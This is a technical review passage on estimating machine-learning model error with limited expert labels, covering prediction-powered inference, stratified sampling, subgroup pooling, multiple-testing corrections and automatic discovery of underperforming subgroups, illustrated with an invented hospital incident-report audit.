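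However, the method first needs a fully labelled set to learn where the predictors fail, and Brawand and colleagues did not count those labels in the budget. A hospital that checks its embeddings every month could reuse the set for many checks, but for a single audit the extra labels might cancel the gain. Compared with the better single-predictor version, using two predictors narrowed the intervals by 7.5% on income data but by only 1.7% on bank-marketing data, where 90–94% of items went to the cheap predictor alone. One of the four tests used AI-written hospital summaries, but no clinician judged them. The "expert" labels recorded whether the researchers had deliberately altered the matching patient record.

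### Sampling gains and estimation gains

Stratification and PPI both use the same machine scores, so their benefits may overlap. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured each benefit separately in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took four collections in which people had already judged every item, hid the judgements, and revealed only those that each method selected. In three collections, people had chosen between two AI answers. In the fourth, they had checked whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported the answers. The main tests used a quarter of the judgements.

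The reference method divided the items into ten strata by machine score, allocated labels to each stratum in proportion to its size, and averaged the human judgements, weighting each stratum by its share of the population. Without stratifying by score, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was 7–62% higher on the preference collections and 1.5 to 3 times as high for most of the question-answering systems.

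Adding a PPI-style correction to the stratified sample reduced the error by only another 1.00–5.27%, even with the best possible weights, which an analyst could not know in practice. Items in a narrow stratum have almost the same score, so the scores contain little further information about which of them people will judge differently. Without score strata, the correction cut the error by 5–38% on the preference collections. An analyst who has already drawn a simple random sample should therefore use PPI, but one who has not yet sampled can get most of the benefit by stratifying on the score.

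Liu and colleagues tested unequal allocation by giving more labels to strata where the machine scores implied more uncertainty. The error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for one of the others. In that system's top stratum, the scores were close to 1, so the rule cut the number of labels from 25 to five. But people had approved only 77% of the answers in that stratum, so the rule took labels away from a place where the machine scores were often wrong.

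Finding such strata with a pilot sample uses up labels. Allocations learned from a pilot did worse than those based on scores alone for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations did better than scores alone for 17 of the 19, but for only one of the eight combinations of preference task and machine judge. With the averaged allocation, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 88% of the time.

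The comparison also casts doubt on results for methods that choose individual items. One such method, RobustASI, beat a version of itself that used uniform sampling on 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the plain stratified average on only four. Brawand and colleagues did not compare their method with a plain stratified average, so it isn't clear how much of their 20% would remain if they had.

A sampling plan can estimate each system's performance more precisely and still pick the best system less often. With 250 labels per system, the unequal allocation lowered the estimation error for most systems but picked the true best one in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. An analyst choosing an embedding model should therefore use old labels, if available, to check how often the sampling plan picks the best model.

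Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within five to ten score strata, or fewer for small budgets, and a weighted average of the human labels. At the hospital, the analyst could ask the language model for the probability that each report is mismatched, sort the reports into five equal groups by that score, and give the pharmacist 20 random reports from each. This plan doesn't require a pilot, a weight λ or a second round of labelling.

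### Sending experts the disagreements

Another use of expert time is to improve the machine labels themselves. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, a September study, used disagreement between language models to find the cases most worth an expert's attention. Two education researchers had written a codebook, a set of definitions for labelling what tutors do in mathematics lessons. Six language models from different companies applied an early version of it to 6,595 tutor utterances. The researchers scored each utterance by

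D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ 6

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if all six differ. An even split between two labels gives 1/2.58 = 0.39.

Each expert then labelled 60 contested utterances and explained each decision, which took just under three hours. A language model used the 120 answers to rewrite the codebook. The six models applied the new version to 4,032 other utterances with expert labels, and their combined accuracy was 64.9%, up from 53.4% with the early codebook. With the version that the experts had revised by hand over six months, accuracy was 57.8%. Accuracy was also lower when the experts instead answered questions about the disagreements (60.5% at best) or edited revisions proposed by a language model (53.7% at best).

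The experts had already finished the six-month project, at roughly 300 hours each by their own estimate, and knew the material well when they labelled the contested cases, so the result does not mean that three hours can replace six months. The study by He and colleagues also had no comparison in which experts labelled and explained randomly chosen utterances, so some of the gain may come from the explanations rather than the choice of cases. Still, in a separate check on 825 utterances, the models' accuracy fell as their disagreement rose, so disagreement does identify difficult cases.

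D cannot detect errors that all the models share. It is 0 whenever all six models agree, whether their label is right or wrong, so the expert does not see these cases. In Kohli's experiment, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Suppose six models agree on 8,000 of the hospital's 10,000 reports and are all wrong on 5% of those. A pharmacist who reads only the contested reports will miss all 400 of these errors. If the analyst sets aside 60 labels for random reports on which the models agree, the pharmacist can expect to find three of the errors, with about a 5% chance of finding none. The random labels can also contribute to an estimate of the mismatch rate, because their selection probabilities are known. Labels for the most contested reports alone are not enough for that estimate, because every other report had no chance of selection.

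### A correct total and a wrong subgroup

PPI guarantees an unbiased estimate for the whole collection from which the analyst drew the labelled sample, but not for parts of that collection. Suppose that 10% of the hospital's reports concern children, and the language model is unbiased on adult reports but misses most of the mismatches among children's reports.

| Group | Share of reports | Machine's rate | True rate | Machine's rate plus 5 points |
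|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90% | 19% | 19% | 24% |
| Children | 10% | 9% | 59% | 14% |
| All | 100% | 18% | 23% | 23% |

The machine's overall rate is five points too low. The error measured in the labelled sample matches this on average, so the corrected total of 23% is right. But the five points average together no error for adults and a 50-point error for children. Adding five points to each group's predicted rate makes the adult figure five points too high and leaves the children's figure 45 points too low. An analyst comparing the corrected rates would conclude that the embedding works better for children than for adults.

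More unlabelled reports would only make the wrong figures more precise. The correction for children has to come from children's reports, because E[Y − f] among children is a different quantity from E[Y − f] in the whole collection. Chen and colleagues therefore give each group its own labels, correction and weight when they compare two groups. A random sample of 100 reports would contain about ten from children, enough to suggest a problem of this size but not to measure it well.

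Uncertainty-based and disagreement-based selection can make this failure harder to find. If the language model is confidently wrong about children's reports, uncertainty-based selection will rarely send them to the pharmacist. If other language models make the same mistake, disagreement-based selection will not send them at all. Proportional sampling within score strata would still select about ten of them, but the pattern could go unnoticed if ages are not recorded.

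## Estimating mismatch in small subgroups that are already defined

If the hospital records patients' ages, the analyst can estimate a mismatch rate for children alone. Other recorded traits may matter too. For example, combining five wards, four age bands and two shifts makes 40 groups. Suppose the pharmacist labels eight random reports from each group, or 320 in total. Eight labels are too few to judge a group on their own, but the 312 labels from the other groups may help.

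### Why separate estimates are noisy

Suppose the true mismatch rate is 10% in every group. With eight labels per group, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/8), or 10.6 percentage points. On average, 17 of the 40 groups would have no observed mismatches and seven or eight would have an observed rate of 25% or more, even though the embedding works equally well for all of them.

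Real differences are hard to detect for the same reason. If one group's rate were 20% instead of 10%, the pharmacist would have to label roughly 85 of its reports for a standard test to detect the difference 80% of the time. Labeling that many in all 40 groups would take about 3,400 labels.

Combining traits shrinks groups quickly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race had fewer than 25 patients.

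Larger data sets have the same problem. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, covered 78 groups. The median group had 308 patients and the smallest had 30. In its simulations, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference on a fairness measure was 9% with 500 patients per group and 73% with 8,000. The exact figures are doubtful, because the minimum detectable differences it lists are too small to be consistent with these percentages. Still, the median group was far smaller than 8,000 patients.

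### Partial pooling

Partial pooling moves each group's observed rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further if the group has few labels:

estimate = m + w(r − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Here r is the group's observed rate, m is the overall rate and n is the number of labels in the group. The variance of a single label, s², is about m(1 − m), and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups.

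Suppose the pharmacist finds 4 mismatches in the 8 reports about children on the surgical ward at night. If the overall rate is 10% and τ is 5 points, then w = 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.09/8) = 0.18, and the estimate falls from 50% to about 17% (10% + 0.18 × 40 points). Adding 36 imaginary reports with a 10% mismatch rate to the 8 real ones would give the same result.

The estimate depends heavily on both n and τ. For a group with an observed rate of 50%, it would be:

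| Labels in the group | τ = 5 points | τ = 10 points | τ = 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 29% | 41% |
| 30 | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| 100 | 39% | 47% | 49% |

If the true rates follow a bell curve around 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, 17% is a much better estimate than 50%. Almost no group would have a true rate near 50%, so a result of 4 in 8 would mostly be due to chance. Across all groups, the typical error would fall from about 10.6 points to 4.5.

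But if this group's true rate is 50%, partial pooling would make us miss a real failure. The pooled 95% interval runs from about 8% to 26%, which excludes the true rate, while the interval from the eight labels alone runs from 16% to 84%. Such a failure is possible even with a τ of 5 points. If 39 groups had a rate of 10% and one had a rate of 42%, the standard deviation would also be 5 points, but the rates would be far from a bell curve.

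The analyst also has to estimate τ from the same labels. Chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of 10.6 points, and a τ of 5 points would raise it only to 11.7. With 40 groups, the estimate of τ could easily be anything from 0 to about 9 points, which would put the pooled estimate for the children's group between 10% and 27%. The raw count, 4 in 8, is therefore worth reporting next to the pooled figure.

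### Borrowing from related groups

Groups that share a trait may have similar mismatch rates, so the overall rate is not always the best value to pull a small group's estimate towards. Several methods published between 2021 and 2024 use this idea.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, estimate a classifier's error rates in each group by modelling how the scores it gives to individual items are distributed for each group and true label. They assume that groups with a trait in common have similar distributions. They tested this on simulated heart-risk predictions and on samples of 5,000 drawn from 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients. In all six simulated settings, at least one version of the model was more accurate than estimating each group separately, and the improvement was largest for small groups.

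However, when traits interacted, a version of the model that only added up their individual effects had much larger errors than the separate estimates. A check on held-out data revealed the problem, because the model predicted scores less accurately than a smoothed curve of each group's own scores did.

Herlihy and colleagues propose structured regression, which models the error rate directly. For example, a base rate of 8%, plus 5 points for children and 4 for nights, gives 17% for children at night. Each group also has its own term, so the model can represent a group that does worse than its traits suggest. A penalty pulls all the terms towards zero. With no penalty, the method returns the rate estimated separately for each group, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. The method works best if a few terms explain most of the differences between groups.

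Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 diabetes admissions as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Structured regression was much more accurate than estimating each group separately or using model-based metrics, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than those from separate estimates and contained the true value about as often as intended. The intervals from model-based metrics were too narrow. Simple partial pooling was about as accurate as structured regression, so most of the gain did not require the more complex model.

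A second test used 4,282 speech recordings from 105 speakers. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, combinations of race and gender seemed to affect transcription errors beyond the separate effects of each trait. The evidence for this disappeared when they averaged the errors for each speaker. A hospital group whose eight reports all came from one nurse would raise the same concern, because those reports may not be independent.

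*SureMap* also adds up the effects of traits, but assumes that each set of effects follows a bell curve. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, choose the widths of these curves with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates a method's error without knowing the true rates. In the simplest case, all groups have the same sampling variance v, and D is the average squared distance of their observed rates from m. The estimated squared error is then

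(1 − w)²D + (2w − 1)v

which is smallest at w = 1 − v/D. In the hospital, v is 0.09/8 = 0.01125 and D is about 0.01375, so w is again 0.18. The analyst doesn't have to set aside any labels for tuning.

*SureMap* clearly beat its competitors, including structured regression, on diabetes records and on a language model's income predictions. On speech recognition it did about as well as an older pooling method. The gains were larger when it could use results from other users of the same model. For an income classifier tested across 50 US states and territories, its typical error was half that of separate estimates, and it improved on them in 48 of the 50. It needs only each group's average and count, so hospitals could share these without sharing reports. Khodak and colleagues warn that pooling makes groups look more alike than they are, which could make a model seem fairer than it is.

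Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, move each group's estimated rate towards a rate predicted from the group's features, such as its topic and the language model's confidence. They assume that the groups' rates vary around these predictions by a similar amount. In tests of four small language models on multiple-choice questions, this reduced squared error by 30% on average compared with estimating each group separately, and made intervals about 20% narrower. On one collection of text-generation tasks with mostly large groups, the predictions were poor and the combined estimates were slightly worse than the separate ones.

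### A test from September 2026

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) measured how much each component contributes. They estimated the accuracy of the language model phi-4 on 34 types of task, using about 27 labels for each. They compared two kinds of extra information available for every question: whether a small older model had answered it correctly, and the share of many older models that had answered it correctly. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

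| Method | One older model | Many older models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| With a correction like PPI's | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Also pooled towards a rate predicted from the older models | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Also pooled among related tasks | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Pulling each group's estimate towards the overall rate barely helped on its own. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the full method with many older models helped almost as much as doubling the number of labels. At the hospital, the analyst could pull each group's estimate towards the mismatch rate predicted by a language model. If that model misses mismatches in children's reports, this would pull the children's estimate in the wrong direction.

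Adding labels does not correct a biased sample. Kawano and colleagues showed this in a separate test with users' ratings of chatbot answers. They made rejected answers about twice as likely to be sampled as other answers, and the bias persisted as the number of labels grew. The pharmacist's eight reports per group should therefore be chosen at random, not because somebody has complained about them.

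In the main tests, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 93–95% of groups. This is an average over groups, so with 40 groups, a method could reach 95% even if its intervals missed the true value for the two groups where the embedding fails.

### Testing 40 groups at once

An analyst who tests each of 40 groups at the 5% level will flag two on average even if none differs from the rest. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%.

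The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, so each test uses a threshold of 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%, but it misses more real failures. Suppose the pharmacist labels 30 reports per group and the normal mismatch rate is 10%. The test flags a group with seven or more mismatches without the correction, and ten or more with it. If a group's true mismatch rate is 30%, the test flags it 84% of the time without the correction but only 41% of the time with it.

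The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of flags that are false, instead of the chance of making any false flag. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for subgroups:

1. Sort the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the group is no different.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most (k/m) × 5%.
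3. Flag the k groups with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the four worst groups have 10, 9, 9 and 7 mismatches in 30 reports each, with p-values of 0.0005, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.026. The thresholds are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, so the procedure flags the first three groups. Bonferroni would flag only the group with 10 mismatches.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) combines this procedure with a test that flags a group only if its disparity exceeds a preset tolerance. The paper proves that this limits false flags in large samples when the groups don't overlap. The proof wouldn't cover an audit that separately tests "children" and "children at night", which overlap.

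They also propose more sensitive tests for early warning, where missing a failure is worse than a false alarm. With their settings, the most sensitive test flags 12.6% of groups exactly at the tolerance, compared with 5% for the strict test. By their formulas, it detects 74% of groups whose disparity is two standard errors above the tolerance, while the strict test detects 64%. But an ordinary one-sided test with the same 12.6% false alert rate at the tolerance would detect about 80%, so relaxing the threshold works better.

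Skipping the correction can lead to false positives. *FairTree* (2026), which uses Bonferroni in its subgroup audits, reports that a competing tool tuned to detect real differences also produced far too many false positives.

### Oversampling a suspected group

When a group seems to have a high mismatch rate, the pharmacist can label more of its reports. Suppose the analyst draws 30 new reports about children on the surgical ward at night. If the true mismatch rate is 50%, the pharmacist will find about 15 mismatches, which gives a 95% interval of 31–69%. If the true rate is 10%, the pharmacist will find about three, which gives an interval of 2–27%. Thirty new labels are usually enough to distinguish a severe failure from bad luck, which pooling the original eight could not do.

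The new estimate should leave out the original eight reports, because the analyst chose this group for its bad result on them. Pooling with τ still set at 5 points would lower the new rate from 50% (15 in 30) to 28%. After a result like that, the group's own rate is the better estimate. To calculate the hospital's overall rate, the analyst has to reweight the labels to undo the oversampling.

Labeling 30 new examples in each of the 40 groups would take 1,200 labels, so pooling is still useful when the budget is fixed and every group needs a reasonable estimate. To choose groups for a closer look, the analyst could rank them by both the size of the disparity and its p-value, as the statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) does. Ranking by pooled estimates alone could push a small group with a severe failure down the list.

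### Choosing labels to compare two groups

An analyst may want to know how much worse the embedding is for children than for adults. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, June 2026) proposes a method that chooses which examples experts label to make such a comparison as precise as possible. Like PPI, it combines expert labels with machine predictions.

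OPAL gives each item x a probability π(x) of going to the expert, and aims to minimise

average of c(x)/π(x)

subject to the labelling budget. This is the part of the estimate's variance that depends on the choice of labels. For a difference between two rates, c(x) is the expected squared prediction error divided by the square of the group's share of the data. The ideal π(x) is proportional to the square root of c(x). If children account for 10% of reports and the predictions are equally good for both groups, a child's report should be nine times as likely to go to the pharmacist as an adult's. Each group then gets half of the labels.

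In practice, estimates of the prediction error are noisy. For each group, OPAL therefore fits a smooth curve that maps the machine's uncertainty to a labelling probability. It then weights each label by the inverse of that probability.

The main experiment used chest X-rays from 19,596 patients, 21% of them under 40. The researchers compared the odds (the rate divided by one minus the rate) of an enlarged heart in younger and older patients. When OPAL had labels for 10–20% of the patients, random labelling without predictions would have needed nearly three times as many labels to match its precision.

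Much of that gain probably came from giving younger patients more labels. Based on the published counts, the best split gives them 58% of the labels. This split alone, without any predictions, would make each label worth about 1.9 random ones. The rival method, which chose items in proportion to their uncertainty, divided its labels between the groups according to group size. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much OPAL would add to a well-chosen split.

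OPAL's advantage varied in the other experiments. In a study of 932 breast cancer patients, the classifier for one subtype was weak, and choosing cases to label by uncertainty was no better than labeling at random and ignoring the predictions. OPAL did better, particularly with larger budgets. In a study of proteins with more balanced groups, every method that used predictions did as well as random labels alone would with at least twice as many labels, and OPAL was only slightly ahead. With fewer than 500 labels, OPAL's 90% intervals sometimes contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

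OPAL also requires the analyst to choose the comparison before labelling starts. Ma and Candès leave planning for several comparisons at once to future work, so OPAL is not yet a way to audit all 40 groups.

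## Studies of automatic search for unknown subgroups

OPAL and the pooling methods all start from a list of groups, but the trait that matters may not appear in any record. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from chest X-rays. Models that detect collapsed lungs can learn to rely on chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. These models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, who may still need treatment. If the hospital doesn't record drains, comparing patients by age or sex will not reveal the failure. Researchers call this problem hidden stratification, a term *Domino* traces to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

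Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, automatically searches for unknown subgroups. It doesn't need labels for the groups, but it does need labels for the items to determine which ones the model gets wrong.

### How Domino searches

Domino takes three inputs for each item: a vector z from a second model, the correct label y, and the label ŷ that the tested model gives. At the invented hospital, y would be the cause that the pharmacist names, and ŷ the implied label that the report gets from its neighbours. The method has three steps:

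1. **Embed.** The second model, often CLIP for photographs, turns every item into a vector.
2. **Cluster.** A mixture model groups items that have similar vectors and also similar combinations of y and ŷ.
3. **Describe.** Domino takes the average vector of each cluster, subtracts the average of the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose own vector best matches the difference.

In the second step, the weight of cluster j for an item is

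P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

P(j) is the cluster's share of the items, and the other terms give the chance of finding this vector, this correct label and this predicted label in the cluster. Dividing by the total over all clusters gives the probability that the item belongs to cluster j.

Suppose there are two clusters, an ordinary one with 90% of the reports and a suspicious one with 10%. A double-dose report has the implied label "storage fault", and its vector fits both clusters equally well. In the ordinary cluster, half of the reports are double doses and half have the implied label "storage fault". In the suspicious cluster, both shares are 90%. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, so the report has a 26% chance of belonging to the suspicious cluster. With γ = 10, the chance is above 99.9%.

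A large γ therefore produces clusters that share a type of error, and a small γ produces clusters that share content. Analysts often need a γ well above 1, because when vectors have many coordinates, P(z | j) can differ so much between clusters that it outweighs the labels.

The need for labels is a serious obstacle when few are available. In the earlier example of an unrecorded 2% subgroup, a random sample of 200 labels would contain only two or three of the subgroup's mismatches, too few for any clustering method to pick out reliably. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which groups errors by the training examples that influenced them, likewise notes that its method can find a kind of error only if the labelled data already contains it.

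A language model could label all 10,100 reports, which would provide many more apparent errors, but the search would miss any mismatches that the language model misses.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Real data doesn't come with a list of its unknown groups to check a search against, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests in which they knew where the model did badly. The tests used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some tests, a subclass was rare in the training data. In others, a class tended to occur with an irrelevant trait, or one subclass had many wrong labels.

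Domino found the weak group in only 36% of the tests, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods and a good result in 2022. For photographs, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35–41% of tests, depending on the type of failure.

The scoring was also generous because it used only the top ten items of whichever discovered cluster best matched the known group. An analyst who didn't already know the group would also have to read the other clusters and decide which were false leads.

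Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for errors that are close neighbours. They link each item to its nearest neighbours in the second model's embedding. The manifold compactness of a group is the number of links inside it divided by the number of items. If 20 reports have 100 links among themselves, the score is 5. Their method, MCSD, then chooses a group of limited size that maximises

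(total error of the items) + λ × (number of links inside the group)

With λ = 0.1, 20 scattered reports with an error of 1 each and no links score 20. A tight group of 20 reports with an average error of 0.8 and 100 links scores 16 + 10 = 26, so MCSD ranks the tight group higher.

Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 public settings from the Domino benchmark. The table shows the percentage of the top ten items that belonged to the known group. Spotlight is an older method that looks for dense regions with many errors. Like Domino, PlaneSpot clusters on an embedding and errors together, but it uses a different embedding and clustering algorithm.

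| Method | Irrelevant trait | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weak evidence because MCSD maximises compactness directly. Precision is a fairer test, and there MCSD improved on Domino by a substantial margin of about 9–11 points.

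The researchers also tested MCSD on data without planted failures. One model recognised blond hair in 76.4% of photographs of blond people, but in only 33.8% of those in the group MCSD found. The sampled photographs from that group all showed men. On toxic online comments, accuracy was 61.2% overall but 25.2% in the group MCSD found, which mostly contained comments that spoke positively about minorities.

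The results for chest X-rays are harder to interpret. Among ill patients, the five images that Yu and colleagues displayed from the discovered group were all frontal views. About 85% of the images in a closely related collection are frontal, so five random images would all be frontal about 44% of the time. Among healthy patients, all five were side views, which is very unlikely to be chance. But even a group consisting only of misread side views wouldn't show that the model does badly on side views in general.

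### Whether people draw the right conclusions

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether discovered groups lead people to make true statements about a model. They trained an image model to detect everyday objects and focused on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each of these five objects, they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of errors, 60 in all.

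Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group they saw up to 20 photographs, with the model's errors marked, and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. They also selected the photographs that fitted their description and rated how hard the description was to write. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

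The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description, whether or not the model had detected the object. They ranked the candidates with CLIP, checked them by hand, and kept up to 40 matches per description. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and dropped the other 44. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the same object.

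| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Standard error, in points | 6.7 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the testable hypotheses from its groups were wrong. Even when people read random errors, about a third of the hypotheses were correct.

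The researchers left 44 hypotheses untested because too few photographs fitted them, so these hypotheses may include the small subgroups that are hardest to find in other ways. Using CLIP to find matching photographs may also have favoured Domino, which often uses CLIP embeddings.

Most of the photographs in a group could fit a description and the resulting hypothesis could still be wrong. For Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of photographs that fitted was almost uncorrelated with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all testable hypotheses from the two methods.

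Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods group errors together. Suppose 200 of the hospital's reports come from night shifts and the embedding misplaces 20 of them, the same 10% rate as during the day. If those 20 lie close together, a search for errors may return them as a group. The pharmacist would see these 20 night reports but not the 180 that were placed correctly, and could easily conclude that the embedding fails at night.

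People also interpreted the same photographs differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, including one where they all wrote that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. The viewers had similar training, so people from different professions, such as a pharmacist and a nurse, might differ even more.

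### Newer tests with prepared answers

Several later studies have checked methods' results against prepared answers instead of repeating this test of people's conclusions. *HiBug2* (2025), which describes a newer tool for finding groups of errors, reports that the field still has no standard evaluation, partly because people may define the attributes of the same data very differently.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with descriptions instead of clusters. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". An image-and-text model scores how well each detected object fits the condition, and a statistical test checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. Zhang and colleagues point out that noisy grouping can produce a high error rate in one group, so a high rate doesn't prove that the model being tested has a systematic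 problem.

For a new benchmark, three experienced computer vision researchers defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching them to images. On the object-detection part, 73% of GH-ESD's top ten results were right, compared with 63% for the best competitor. But the researchers had replaced the model's predictions with correct answers for every object outside the defined groups. Real data would contain many other errors that could interfere with the search.

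The statistical test also calls for caution because its main version keeps the steepest slope from many short stretches of the data, and one slope can easily be steep by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that requires a strong, statistically significant rank correlation.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object to using a second model to explain clusters of errors, because its descriptions may be unrelated to why the tested model failed and may add biases of their own. Their method works with models that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and then use only those concepts to choose a class. It clusters the errors by which concepts the model got wrong. This connects the explanation to the model's own calculation, but an ordinary text embedding has no such layer of concepts.

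### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, published in October 2026, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues ran a large test with 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects enlarged hearts. They fitted a simplified version of Domino to 22,263 images and measured the results on another 22,281, so that chance errors in the images used to form a cluster could not make it look bad.

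The simplified version clusters on CLIP embeddings and the model's predictions, without the correct labels, so a hospital could assign new patients to groups before confirming their diagnoses. But Bissoto and colleagues still needed correct labels to calculate each group's accuracy.

The search produced 15 groups with accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92. For 17 groups defined by metadata such as age, sex and other diseases, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The table shows some of the discovered groups. Sensitivity is the share of images with an enlarged heart that the model detects, and specificity is the share of images without one that it classifies correctly.

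| Group | Associated traits | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers, X-ray taken from behind | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A6 | None found | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| A4 | Support devices, otherwise unexplained | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| A14 | Support devices, otherwise unexplained | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

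Group A5 has by far the lowest accuracy, but its defining trait is that the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost every image in it. Those predictions were an input to the clustering, so part of the gap comes from how the groups were formed. When a model predicts an enlarged heart for every image in a group, its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and its accuracy is the share of images that do show one.

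A rough calculation suggests that splitting the images by the model's prediction alone, without any embedding, would produce almost the same range of accuracy as the 15 groups. On the whole test set, the model had a sensitivity of 0.47, a specificity of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.87, which implies that about 15% of the images show an enlarged heart. Of 1,000 images, the model would flag about 70 of the 149 with an enlarged heart and 51 of the 851 without one. Its prediction would therefore be correct for about 58% of the 121 flagged images and 91% of the 879 others.

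Bissoto and colleagues also report the AUC, which does not depend on how common the disease is. It was 0.67 in A5 and 0.86 overall. But selecting high-scoring images tends to lower the AUC too, because it removes the images the model can most easily rule out. A fairer comparison would split the metadata groups by prediction too.

The earlier paper *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, tested different values of γ, the weight given to predictions. As γ increased, the performance gap between the best and worst groups grew, and at high values the groups became less uniform in their known traits. The researchers chose a value just before uniformity dropped sharply. In a collection of skin images, the method found a group with only 5% accuracy. The group contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so nearly all the errors must have been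 benign lesions classified as malignant.

Some of the October findings are less circular. Many images in A10 showed pacemakers, which suggested that the model relied on them. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on A10, its balanced accuracy on images with pacemaker annotations rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. There were only 200 such images, so an improvement of that size could be due to chance.

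The groups without a full explanation may be the most useful to an expert. Seven of the 15 descriptions contain the word "unknown", even though the collection has unusually rich metadata. Groups A4 and A14 are both associated with support devices such as tubes, but the model's sensitivity differs by 24 points between them. Neither has a strong recorded association with the model's predictions, so something else in the images may explain the difference. The researchers recommend that a specialist examine such groups and that, in the meantime, doctors review the affected patients themselves.

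### Predicting the missing metadata

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) proposes CAPRA, a method for cases where people know which traits might matter but have no records of them. CAPRA predicts traits such as age band, camera type and image quality from the image itself, then uses a small set of images with known metadata to correct the predictions.

The corrected probability of a trait is a weighted average:

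(1 − λ) × (adjusted model probability) + λ × (observed share in the labelled set)

Suppose a similar method predicts with a probability of 0.90 that the patient in an incident report is a child. In the labelled set, only 60% of the reports with that prediction concerned children. With λ = 0.5, the corrected probability is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75. CAPRA gives less weight to uncertain cases such as this one, and more weight to traits that it predicts reliably and for which the model's performance varies.

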